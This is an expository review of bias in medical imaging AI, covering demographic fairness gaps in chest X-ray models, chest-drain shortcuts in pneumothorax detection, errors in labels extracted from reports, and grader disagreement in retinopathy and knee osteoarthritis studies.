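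Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found contrary evidence in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the method and the settings. Networks whose features revealed more about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses. The correlation was 0.71 for race in detecting pleural effusion and 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task. Because these correlations compare whole networks, a training setting that affected both the features and the gaps could also have produced them.

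They obtained stronger evidence by changing how the networks were trained. Some of their training methods penalise features that reveal the patient's group, much like the method Bissoto and colleagues tried on skin lesions. Others give more weight to the group with the worst results. Several of these methods nearly closed the gaps while keeping a similar overall AUC, which suggests that group information contributed to the gaps. The clearest example was enlarged hearts, where ordinary networks had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Age is a legitimate clue to many diseases, so this is not necessarily evidence of a harmful shortcut.

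A more direct test would compare which image regions networks rely on. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) train one network to detect disease on balanced data and another to recognise a patient attribute. They then check whether the network being tested ranks image regions more like the attribute network than the disease network. On chest X-rays, they tested this for sex but not for race. Traces of race are spread over the whole image, so they might be harder to locate with this method.

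### Fair at one hospital, unfair at another

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a network that is fair at the hospital that trained it stays fair elsewhere. They compared fairness gaps in MIMIC-CXR with those in images from other hospitals for 16 combinations of disease and patient group. Networks with higher overall accuracy in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as well. In five of these combinations, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak.

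A network trained at Stanford classified ill men and ill women there as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. The change of hospital affected women more, though nobody had introduced a new bias against them, and a fairness test at Stanford could not have revealed this.

Across 42 comparisons, selecting the network whose features revealed least about the patients' group gave smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than selecting the network with the smallest gap at the first hospital. This is some support for removing such information, although its presence does not prove that a network uses it. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so the result for race comes from just two American hospitals.

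For "no finding", networks with more equal error rates across groups had less equal calibration, meaning that a stated risk of 30%, for example, was less accurate for some groups than for others. When disease rates differ between groups, no realistic network can completely equalise both error rates and calibration.

### Models trained on images and text

Some newer models learn from X-rays paired with the radiologists' written reports, without separate disease labels. A user can then ask about a finding in words. In principle, such a model might avoid biases in the labels, although the reports come from the same doctors.

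In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the vision-language model CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero matched or exceeded the radiologists in detecting three findings, with AUCs from 0.917 to 0.938, but its gaps in missed diagnoses between demographic groups were larger than theirs. In MIMIC-CXR, it more often classified ill patients as healthy if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40.

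The comparison with the radiologists by patient race is uncertain. About 5% of all CheXpert images come from Black patients, so if the test set is similar, it contains only about 36 such images. The study's P values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, probably depend more on the number of computer resamples than on the number of patients. The results for age are more convincing. On Spanish images, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 percentage points for 45 of 48 findings.

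In the same study, three radiologists guessed the race of patients in 480 X-rays and did barely better than chance. The AUC for recognising Black patients from CheXzero's features was 0.78. Glocker and colleagues obtained almost the same AUC from a network trained on everyday photographs, so the CheXzero result is weak evidence that race caused the missed diagnoses.

A model trained on a wide range of images does not avoid the problem either. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes a comparison of a chest X-ray foundation model with a reference model that the researchers built. In the foundation model, disease-related features differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients.

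Lotfinia and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 117 classifiers suggests that the choice of model has little effect on racial differences in false alarms. The AUC did not differ significantly by race within either hospital for any classifier, but the false alarm rate did for 107 classifiers in MIMIC-CXR and 54 in CheXpert. The median difference between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy images in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert. Neither pretraining on racially balanced images nor deleting mentions of race from the reports reduced the difference. Classifiers built on a network with random weights also showed it, so it evidently does not depend on what a network learns in pretraining. These classifiers could still have used race, because random weights preserve some information about it.

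When the researchers pooled the hospitals, the AUC did differ significantly by race in 40 classifiers. Most of the Black patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so part of the apparent racial difference was a difference between hospitals. The absence of significant differences within each hospital does not prove that the AUCs were equal. In MIMIC-CXR, the median difference was 0.060, but only a difference above about 0.082 would have been significant.

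Most of the inequality seems to come from applying the same threshold to groups whose scores differ. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the median classifier detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients, with a false alarm rate of 13%, and 70% in White patients, with a false alarm rate of 28%. A lower threshold for Hispanic patients would detect more disease but also cause more false alarms.

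Lotfinia and colleagues did not test race-specific thresholds, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to them. The hospital must know each patient's race, which people may report differently at different times. Combining race with age, sex and insurance multiplies the number of thresholds, and some of the resulting groups are too small for a reliable threshold. A threshold for each X-ray view avoids these problems, because the view is usually recorded with the image, but it corrects only the part of the gap that comes from the view.

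## Collapsed lungs: chest drains and labels taken from reports

A network can learn to recognise a disease by its treatment. The best-studied example comes from ChestX-ray14, the public collection that supplied the NIH images in the pneumonia studies. It contains 112,120 frontal chest X-rays of 30,805 patients, taken at the NIH Clinical Center between 1992 and 2015. Each image is labelled for 14 findings, and software extracted all the labels from radiologists' reports.

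One of the findings is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung shrinks away from the wall. On an X-ray, the edge of the lung can appear as a thin line with no lung tissue beyond it. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray.

Doctors insert a chest drain after diagnosing a pneumothorax, so an X-ray with a drain usually shows a patient who has already been treated. A detector is most useful for patients without a drain, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and radiologists often miss small ones. If most of the pneumothorax cases in a dataset have drains, the dataset underrepresents these patients, which is a sampling bias.

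### A subgroup that the average conceals

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined John Zech's public reproduction of CheXNet. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for those without and 0.87 overall. At a specificity of 50%, the network detected 99% of the cases with a drain and 85% of those without.

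Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification: a class contains subgroups that nobody has labelled, and an average score conceals poor performance on one of them. If every case is compared with the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

overall AUC = s × (AUC with drains) + (1 − s) × (AUC without drains)

where s is the share of cases with a drain. Suppose s is 0.8 and the network can only guess when there is no drain. Its overall AUC would still be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.85.

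The paper gives the share as 80%, but its results don't quite fit that figure. With a share of 80%, the overall AUC should be about 0.91. The reported AUC of 0.87 and the sensitivities both imply a share of around 60%.

Hidden stratification can also occur without drains, when a subgroup is small, has less accurate labels or shows only subtle signs. William Gale's hip fracture network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. In an experiment with everyday photographs, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed three quarters of the dolphin images from the training data. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points for marine mammals overall and by 14 for dolphins.

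The researchers describe three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list and label the important ones in advance, but they may leave some out. They can also look for patterns in a network's errors, as the radiologist did. Finally, software can group images by the network's internal features. For pneumothorax, this grouping produced a high-error group in which 17% of images had a drain and a low-error group in which 84% did. On limb X-rays, the same method failed to separate subgroups the researchers already knew about.

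Averages over several diseases can be just as misleading. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that accept both images and text on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about ChestX-ray14 images. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces.

### Later tests with and without drains

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with networks trained on CheXpert, the Stanford collection. Two data science students searched its pneumothorax images until they found 300 with drains. Each test used 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without. On CheXpert, the AUC was higher with drains than without, but the gap shrank as the training set grew, from 0.109 with 8,000 images to 0.090 with 16,000 and 0.080 with 24,000. On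 NIH images, the gap for the largest training set was 0.156.

To make such tests easier, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues published a set of hand-made drain labels, NEATX, in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023). Two of the researchers, neither with medical training, studied guidelines and separately labelled 3,709 NIH pneumothorax images. They kept the 3,543 on which both were certain. A detector trained on these labels reached an AUC of 0.90 against a radiologist's labels, so people without medical training can evidently recognise drains. But NEATX covers only NIH images labelled as pneumothorax, and a full test also requires drain labels for the other images.

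Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, filled this gap with a detector trained on NEATX. They tested six models that had learned to match X-rays with text. Each model compared an image with the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings" and chose the closer match. The researchers scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), adjusted for prevalence:

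adjusted AUPRC = 1 − log(AUPRC) / log(prevalence)

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Five models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher with drains. At a prevalence of 10%, a difference of 0.30 means that the AUPRC itself is twice as high. The sixth model, CXR-CLIP, was the exception, although the paper's abstract says that all six did worse without drains. CXR-CLIP had an AUC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little performance to lose.

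In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues tested one of the six, MedCLIP, differently. They left its image network unchanged and trained small classifiers on its features, using the NIH pneumothorax labels. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a gap of only 0.028.

### Why the gaps differ

The studies used different comparison images, and this matters more than it may seem.

| Study | Test images | AUC with drains | AUC without drains | Images without pneumothorax |
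|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH | 0.94 | 0.77 | Not divided by drain |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | 0.847 | 0.767 | None with a drain |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | NIH | 0.811 | 0.655 | None with a drain |
| Pedersen and colleagues | NIH | 0.840 | 0.812 | Apparently divided by drain, like the cases |

In the test by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, a network that detected drains perfectly but detected nothing about the lungs would score 1.0 with drains and 0.5 without. If both classes had drains in one group and neither had them in the other, it would score 0.5 in both groups. The small gap between MedCLIP's scores in the two groups is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't rely on drains. A better test would compare pneumothoraces without drains to other images with drains, because a network that relied on drains would rank many of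 those pairs incorrectly.

Drains may also have been less useful for prediction in that test. According to the drain labels, 63% of images with pneumothorax and 46% of those without had a drain. A model that used only these labels to predict pneumothorax would have an AUC of 0.59. The 46% looks high, and the detector that produced it was trained only on pneumothorax images, so it may have mistaken other tubes for drains.

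It also missed drains. Pedersen and colleagues report that three of the five images they inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain". Five conspicuous images are too few to estimate an error rate, but mistakes of either kind mix images with and without drains and can hide a difference between the two groups. They don't always hide it. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) also used automatic drain labels and closely reproduced the original gap on NIH images.

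Researchers still depend on such labels. For CheXpert, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a drain detector with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and discarded every image that the detector did not classify confidently. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reported 97.1% accuracy for its detector on NEATX, but then applied the detector to other hospitals' images and warned of errors there.

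Network design can also affect bias from chest tubes. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) used software to outline the lungs, then examined the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. They report comparable performance with and without tubes.

### How software read the reports

The disease labels are also in doubt. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes the method that produced them for the first version of the dataset, which covered eight findings. Two programs searched the findings and conclusions sections of each report for disease names. A set of grammatical rules then removed diseases that the radiologist had ruled out or mentioned only as a possibility. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", for example, the rules apply "clear of" to all three conditions. If the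 software found no disease, it labelled the image normal.

With these rules, 90% of the software's pneumothorax labels were correct on a set of reports from Indiana that people had already labelled, compared with 32% for an existing program. But the set had only 22 reports with pneumothorax, and the test measured whether the labels matched the reports, not whether they matched the images.

### A report answers a doctor's question

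Radiologists write reports for the doctor who ordered the X-ray. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, points out that radiologists leave out findings the doctor already knows about or does not need. They also know things that the image does not show. For example, a radiologist who knows that the patient has a fever may be more likely to call a cloudy area pneumonia.

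When an intensive care patient is X-rayed every day and the lungs look as bad on the tenth day as on the ninth, the report may say only "no change compared to previous". The labelling software finds no disease mentioned in the report and labels the image normal. Series of X-rays from one patient are common in ChestX-ray14, where patients with more than one image account for 84% of the images and 18 patients have over 100 each.

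These omissions are a form of observer bias because they depend systematically on what the radiologist and the doctor already know. Better software for extracting labels cannot recover a finding that the radiologist left out of the report.

### Checking the labels against the images

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked at 50 images for each label. The table gives the share that showed the finding, first under a lenient rule that accepted any plausible sign and then under a rule closer to clinical practice. The last column is Wang and colleagues' estimate from the Indiana reports.

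| Label | Correct, lenient rule | Correct, clinical rule | Correct according to reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiatus hernia | 94% | 78% | – |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | 60% | 60% | – |
| Pleural thickening | 84% | 52% | – |
| Consolidation | 80% | 66% | – |
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Nodule | 76% | 64% | 96% |
| Oedema | 76% | 40% | – |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |
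| Pleural effusion | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Infiltration | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Mass | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Fibrosis | 46% | 26% | – |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | – |

The worst result was for emphysema, a lung disease, because the software also applied that label to "subcutaneous emphysema", which means air under the skin. Of the images labelled emphysema, 86% showed air under the skin.

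The check was limited because one radiologist did all of it, using images with fewer shades of grey than the originals, and experts often disagree about such findings. The radiologist also checked only the labels that each image had, so the check did not measure how many findings had no label.

Wrong pneumothorax labels could account for most of the gap in performance between cases with and without drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues appear to have tested the network against the dataset's own labels. If 40% of the cases without drains had no pneumothorax, and the network ranked those images like any others without the disease, even a perfect detector would reach an AUC of only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. The measured 0.77 would then correspond to an AUC of 0.95 on correctly labelled cases, about the same as with drains.

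Wrong labels could therefore explain the whole gap, but this estimate is extreme. If 80% of the 50 images had drains, the 60% figure comes from only ten images. If 80% of the labels were correct instead of 60%, the corrected AUC would be 0.84. The mislabelled images may also have looked more suspicious than average, which would lower the corrected AUC further. The gap probably reflects both the shortcut and the labels. Digitally adding a drain to the same X-ray, as Winkler and colleagues did with scale bars on moles, would separate the two effects.

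### Uncertain wording in CheXpert

Radiologists often write that a finding is possible or that they cannot exclude it. Wang and colleagues' software discarded uncertain findings, while the software used at Mount Sinai counted them as present. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) kept them as a separate category, with software that labels each finding as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. The software checks for some uncertain phrases before it looks for negations, because otherwise it would treat "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as a negation.

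In CheXpert, uncertain labels outnumber positive ones by nearly two to one for consolidation and by more than three to one for pneumonia. For pneumothorax, only 1.4% of labels are uncertain, while 9.2% are positive.

Irvin and colleagues trained networks with five ways of handling these labels and tested the networks on 200 examinations that three radiologists had labelled from the images. The table gives the AUCs for three of the findings.

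| Uncertain labels in training | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Counted as absent | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Counted as present | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Replaced by another network's prediction | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Treated as a third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

The difference between the best and worst method was significant for atelectasis and an enlarged heart, but not for consolidation. No single method was best for every finding, probably because the same words mean different things for different findings. Radiologists often write that an image may show "atelectasis versus consolidation". When the panel looked at such images, it often found atelectasis but no consolidation.

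Findings that a report does not mention remain a problem because CheXpert counts them as negative. In the published totals, the positive, uncertain and negative labels for each finding add up to 100%, leaving no separate category for unmentioned findings.

### Why a test with the same labels cannot reveal the error

If the same software labels the training and test images, a network is scored as correct when it reproduces the software's mistakes. Suppose that one network perfectly detects air under the skin but not the lung disease, that another does the reverse, and that neither condition occurs in images without the emphysema label. On a test set labelled by the same software, the first network would have an AUC of 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.93, and the second 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.57. A developer comparing AUCs would therefore choose the first network, even though it cannot detect the lung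 disease.

An external test helps only if its labels have different errors. Radiologists at another hospital also write "no change", so labels taken from their reports will miss some of the same kinds of findings.

Testing a dataset's labels requires new labels from people who view the images without knowing the existing ones. Cheplygina and colleagues compared the ChestX-ray14 labels with three such sets made by experts and found moderate agreement at best, with little or none for pneumonia. Agreement was much higher with boxes that a radiologist had drawn around findings for the dataset's makers, but they had told the radiologist which disease to look for in each image.

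A network can perform well despite imperfect training labels. Irvin and colleagues tested their final model on 500 examinations labelled by majority vote of five radiologists. For four of five findings, the model did at least as well as the labels taken from the reports, even when every uncertain label was counted as correct. Random errors in the training labels had evidently averaged out to some extent, but systematic errors such as the emphysema mistake would not.

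### Labels from language models

Language models have replaced hand-written rules in much of this work, but the size of the improvement depends on which labeller they are compared with. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, tested a small language model on 687 reports that radiologists had labelled. Its F1 score was 0.901, a small but significant gain over CheXpert's rules (0.886) but slightly below CheXbert (0.905), an older language model made for this task.

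Larger models label clear statements well. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* reports that GPT-4o extracted labels from reports on collarbone, elbow and thumb X-rays with 98.1% to 99.0% accuracy, but GPT-4o found only some of the uncertain cases that people had identified.

*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to look for label errors in CT-RATE, a public set of chest CT scans. The model labelled 24,434 reports for 18 abnormalities. Radiologists reviewed a sample of the labels that differed from the dataset's, and judged the model's label correct in 72 of 97 cases. For enlarged lymph nodes, they did so in 91 of 99 cases. This is strong evidence that the model can correct existing labels, although the review could not catch errors that both sets of labels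 shared.

All three studies measured how well a model reads reports. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) compared labels taken from reports with the images themselves. Language models extracted labels from the reports for 1,000 chest X-rays, and three radiologists checked each image without seeing the report. In 619 cases, the majority did not fully agree with the labels.

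This doesn't mean 62% of the labels were wrong, because one doubtful finding was enough for a radiologist to withhold full agreement, and the researchers had deliberately included many X-rays with several findings. A relatively small model had also done part of the labelling. But the radiologists saw the suggested labels before they answered, which may have made them more likely to agree.

The researchers chose the 200 X-rays for their final benchmark from the 381 on which at least two radiologists fully agreed with the labels. These labels are more trustworthy than those taken from reports alone. But the selection leaves out the images on which the radiologists disputed the labels, so a model's score on the benchmark is weak evidence of how it would perform on them.

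## Retinal photographs and knee X-rays: graders who disagree

Labels can be biased even when experts look at every image themselves. This can happen with diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, because its early signs are tiny and doctors have to sort them into grades, usually five.

| Grade | Typical signs in the photograph |
|---|---|
| None | No visible damage |
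| Mild | Only microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the smallest vessels |
| Moderate | More than microaneurysms, for example haemorrhages, but less than severe |
| Severe | Widespread haemorrhages or marked changes in the vessels |
| Proliferative | New, fragile vessels, or bleeding from them |

The step from mild to moderate matters most for the patient, because most guidelines recommend a yearly check for mild disease and closer follow-up from moderate disease onwards. But a microaneurysm and a small haemorrhage both look like red dots, and if the eye shows nothing else, the choice between them decides the grade. Doctors also look for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A flat photograph doesn't show swelling directly, so they look for hard exudates, which are yellowish deposits, near the centre. An image is "referable" if it shows moderate or worse retinopathy,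 macular oedema or both.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a network on 128,175 retinal photographs from the United States and India. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded each image three to seven times, and the majority decided the label. The network's AUC was 0.991 on 8,788 images from American clinics, measured against the majority decision of eight ophthalmologists.

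When deciding whether an image was referable, pairs of those eight doctors gave the same answer on an average of 95.9% of images. This figure is high partly because only 7.8% of the images were referable, so two people who each picked 7.8% of the images at random would agree on about 86%. On the referable images, an average of 77.7% of the doctors agreed, and all eight agreed on only 19.6%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

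κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here is an invented example with 100 images.

| | Grader 2: diseased | Grader 2: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: diseased | 15 | 5 |
| Grader 1: healthy | 5 | 75 |

The graders agree on 90 images, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Each calls 20% of the images diseased, so the chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. With the same formula, the 95.9% agreement among the ophthalmologists gives a kappa of about 0.7 if each called 7.8% of the images referable.

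Kappa measures whether graders agree, not whether they are right. Suppose that both graders overlooked microaneurysms in 10 of the 75 images they called healthy, and that the 10 disputed images are all diseased. Then each grader has found 20 of the 35 patients with the disease, but kappa is still 0.69. If the graders meet to discuss their disagreements, they can correct the 10 disputed images, but they have no reason to look again at the 10 they both missed.

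For a scale with several grades, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the number of steps between the two grades. Confusing "none" with "moderate" therefore counts four times as much as confusing "none" with "mild". This weighting suits an ordered scale, but a grader can miss a lot of mild disease and still have a high kappa.

### What discussion changed

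Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared majority votes with a panel's decision. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs of adequate quality, then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same images but did not join the discussion. The table compares each grader with the consensus. Sensitivity and specificity are for moderate or worse retinopathy, and kappa is quadratic-weighted over all five grades.

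| Grader | Kappa | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 0.82 | 99.1% | 74.6% |
| Specialist B | 0.80 | 99.3% | 74.4% |
| Specialist C | 0.91 | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| Majority of the specialists | 0.91 | 99.4% | 88.1% |
| Ophthalmologist A | 0.84 | 99.1% | 75.2% |
| Ophthalmologist B | 0.80 | 97.9% | 74.9% |
| Ophthalmologist C | 0.82 | 97.5% | 76.4% |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 0.87 | 98.1% | 83.8% |

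Each of the six doctors missed between 18% and 26% of the images with moderate or worse disease, but wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the others. Discussion changed the specialists' majority grade for 113 images and raised it for 97 of them. The majority had seen no retinopathy in 22 images that the panel graded as moderate. Of the 125 images that the panel graded as mild, the majority had called 58 healthy. The majority's kappa was still 0.91, partly because 86 of the 113 changes were a single step and none was larger than two.

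A retina specialist also reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the panel. The most common reason was a missed microaneurysm, in 69 images. In 39 images, the two groups disagreed about whether a spot was a lesion or an artefact, and the panel lowered the grade in 33 of those. In another 30, one group saw a microaneurysm and the other a haemorrhage. The artefacts are partly an instrument bias that becomes an observer bias, because dust or a flaw in the lens leaves the same spot in many photographs, and a doctor who mistakes it for a lesion can repeat the mistake in many patients.

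The specialists discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so any lesion that all three had overlooked stayed unlabelled in the consensus. The sensitivities in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high.

### What the panel's labels did for the model

A panel is too slow to label a large training set. Krause and colleagues trained their new network on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades, and had specialists adjudicate only 3,737 others (0.22% of the training set's size). They used the adjudicated images to choose the network's design and settings, such as the image resolution.

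Measured against the panel's labels, a reconstruction of the 2016 network had an AUC of 0.942 for moderate or worse retinopathy, and the new network had an AUC of 0.986. The adjudicated labels can't account for the whole gain, because the new network also had more training images, a newer design and an input of 779 by 779 pixels instead of 299 by 299. Krause and colleagues did not train the same network with and without the adjudicated set, and they leave the effect of adjudicated labels in training to future work.

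Scoring against the panel's labels did reveal a benefit of higher resolution that majority votes hid. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less at the old resolution, compared with about seven at the new one. For mild or worse retinopathy, raising the resolution increased the network's AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the researchers scored it against the panel, but by less than 0.01 when they scored it against the specialists' majority vote. The majority may often have overlooked microaneurysms, in which case a network that correctly detected them would be marked wrong. For moderate or worse disease, however, higher resolution alone raised the old network's AUC by less against the panel (0.018) than against the majority (0.026).

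Gulshan and colleagues had already found that adding grades per training image brought no gain, but that measured performance was much lower when each image in the evaluation set had only one grade instead of an average of 4.5. Random errors average out over a large training set, whereas each error in an evaluation label directly lowers the network's measured performance.

### Random errors and different thresholds

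Collecting more grades per image reduces only random errors. If each grader mislabels 10% of images at random, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% and a majority of five on 0.9%. If every grader ignores spots below a certain size, a majority of fifty will ignore them too. If graders use different thresholds, adding more graders brings the label closer to the typical threshold, which may not be correct.

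Some specialists in the panel counted hard exudates within two disc diameters of the centre as macular oedema, while others counted only those within one. (A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye.) Each applied their own rule consistently, so having them grade more images would not have made their labels agree. Krause and colleagues discovered the difference during the discussions and left the specialists' independent oedema grades out of the analysis.

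A difference in grading threshold does the most harm when the graders' images also differ. Suppose clinics A and B each photograph 1,000 patients from the same population, and at each clinic 100 images show obvious lesions, 200 show faint spots and 700 are clean. A strict grader labels clinic A's images and counts only the obvious lesions as disease, while a lenient grader labels clinic B's and also counts the faint spots. The labelled prevalence is then 10% at clinic A and 30% at clinic B, although the patients are equally ill.

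The clinics use different cameras, so a network can tell their images apart. A network that uses only the retina will give every faint spot a probability of 50%, because half of them are labelled "diseased", and its AUC on an internal test is 0.97. A network that also recognises the camera can give the faint spots 0% at clinic A and 100% at clinic B, which raises the AUC to 1.00. Training therefore favours a network that learns which clinic took the photograph, even though the clinic carries no information about the patient. At a third clinic, that network may dismiss or flag every faint spot, depending on whether the camera there is more like clinic A's or clinic B's.

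If each grader had labelled half of the images from each clinic, the camera would no longer predict the label, and the difference between the graders would act as noise.

### Estimating each grader's error rates

A majority vote gives a careful grader and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that weights graders by their estimated accuracy, without needing to know the correct labels. It assumes that every image has a true class and that each grader has fixed error rates. With two classes, these are the grader's sensitivity and specificity. With five grades, each grader has a table with the probability of giving each grade for each true grade. The estimation works as follows:

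1. Take the majority vote on each image as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each grader's labels with it to estimate the error rates, and estimate the prevalence.
3. Use these numbers to calculate the probability that each image is diseased.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

odds of disease = prior odds × the product over all graders of [P(grader's label | diseased) / P(grader's label | healthy)]

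Suppose the prevalence is 20%. Grader 1 has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, while graders 2 and 3 each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Grader 1 calls an image diseased and the other two call it healthy. The odds of disease are 0.25 × (0.90 / 0.02) × (0.40 / 0.90) × (0.40 / 0.90) = 2.2, a probability of 69%, so the model labels the image diseased, in agreement with the more accurate grader, although the majority called it healthy.

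It can also correct for strict and lenient graders, provided they label some of the same images. The graders in the two-clinic example have no images in common, so the model can't distinguish a lenient grader from a clinic with sicker patients.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if graders err independently once the true class is known. Suppose instead that graders 1 and 2 trained together and both dismiss faint spots, while grader 3 recognises them. In 1,000 images with the same mix as at one of the clinics, where all 200 faint spots are real disease, the majority vote labels only the 100 obvious cases as diseased. Measured against that vote, graders 1 and 2 look perfect, and grader 3 appears to raise 200 false alarms among 900 healthy patients. Step 3 then reproduces the majority vote, so nothing changes in later rounds. The model ends with a prevalence of 10% instead of 30% and gives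 its lowest rating to grader 3, the only grader who was right.

Graders' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a faint lesion is hard for everyone to see. If the eight ophthalmologists in the study by Gulshan and colleagues had erred independently, all eight would have agreed on about 13% of the referable images. They agreed on 19.6%, which suggests that they tended to find the same images easy or hard. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that their network may do worse on subtle findings that most ophthalmologists would miss.

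### When the scale itself misses something

Even a panel that applies its grading scale perfectly will miss whatever the scale leaves out. Radiologists usually grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, mainly by bony growths at the joint's edges and by how far the space between the bones has narrowed. The scale dates from the 1950s and comes from studies of white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse, or they have painful damage that the scale doesn't measure.

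In 2021 a team led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson tried to separate these explanations, in a study described in The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*. They used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which other researchers later used to "predict" beer drinking. They trained a network mainly to predict the pain that patients had reported for each knee in a questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than the radiologists' grade. The training and tuning data came from 2,877 patients and the test data from 1,295 others, 16% of whom were Black.

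They then fitted a regression that predicted pain from the patient's group and one measure of severity. The coefficient for the group is the gap in pain that remains between groups when patients' knees look equally bad by that measure. The table gives these gaps in points.

| Groups compared | No adjustment | Adjusted for the radiologists' grade | Adjusted for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
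| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain (interval 3% to 16%), and the network's score accounted for 43% (33% to 56%). The network's advantage was almost as large when the researchers reduced its score to five levels, so it did not come from a finer scale. But neither measure predicted an individual's pain well. The grade explained 10% of the variation in pain between knees, and the network's score explained 16%.

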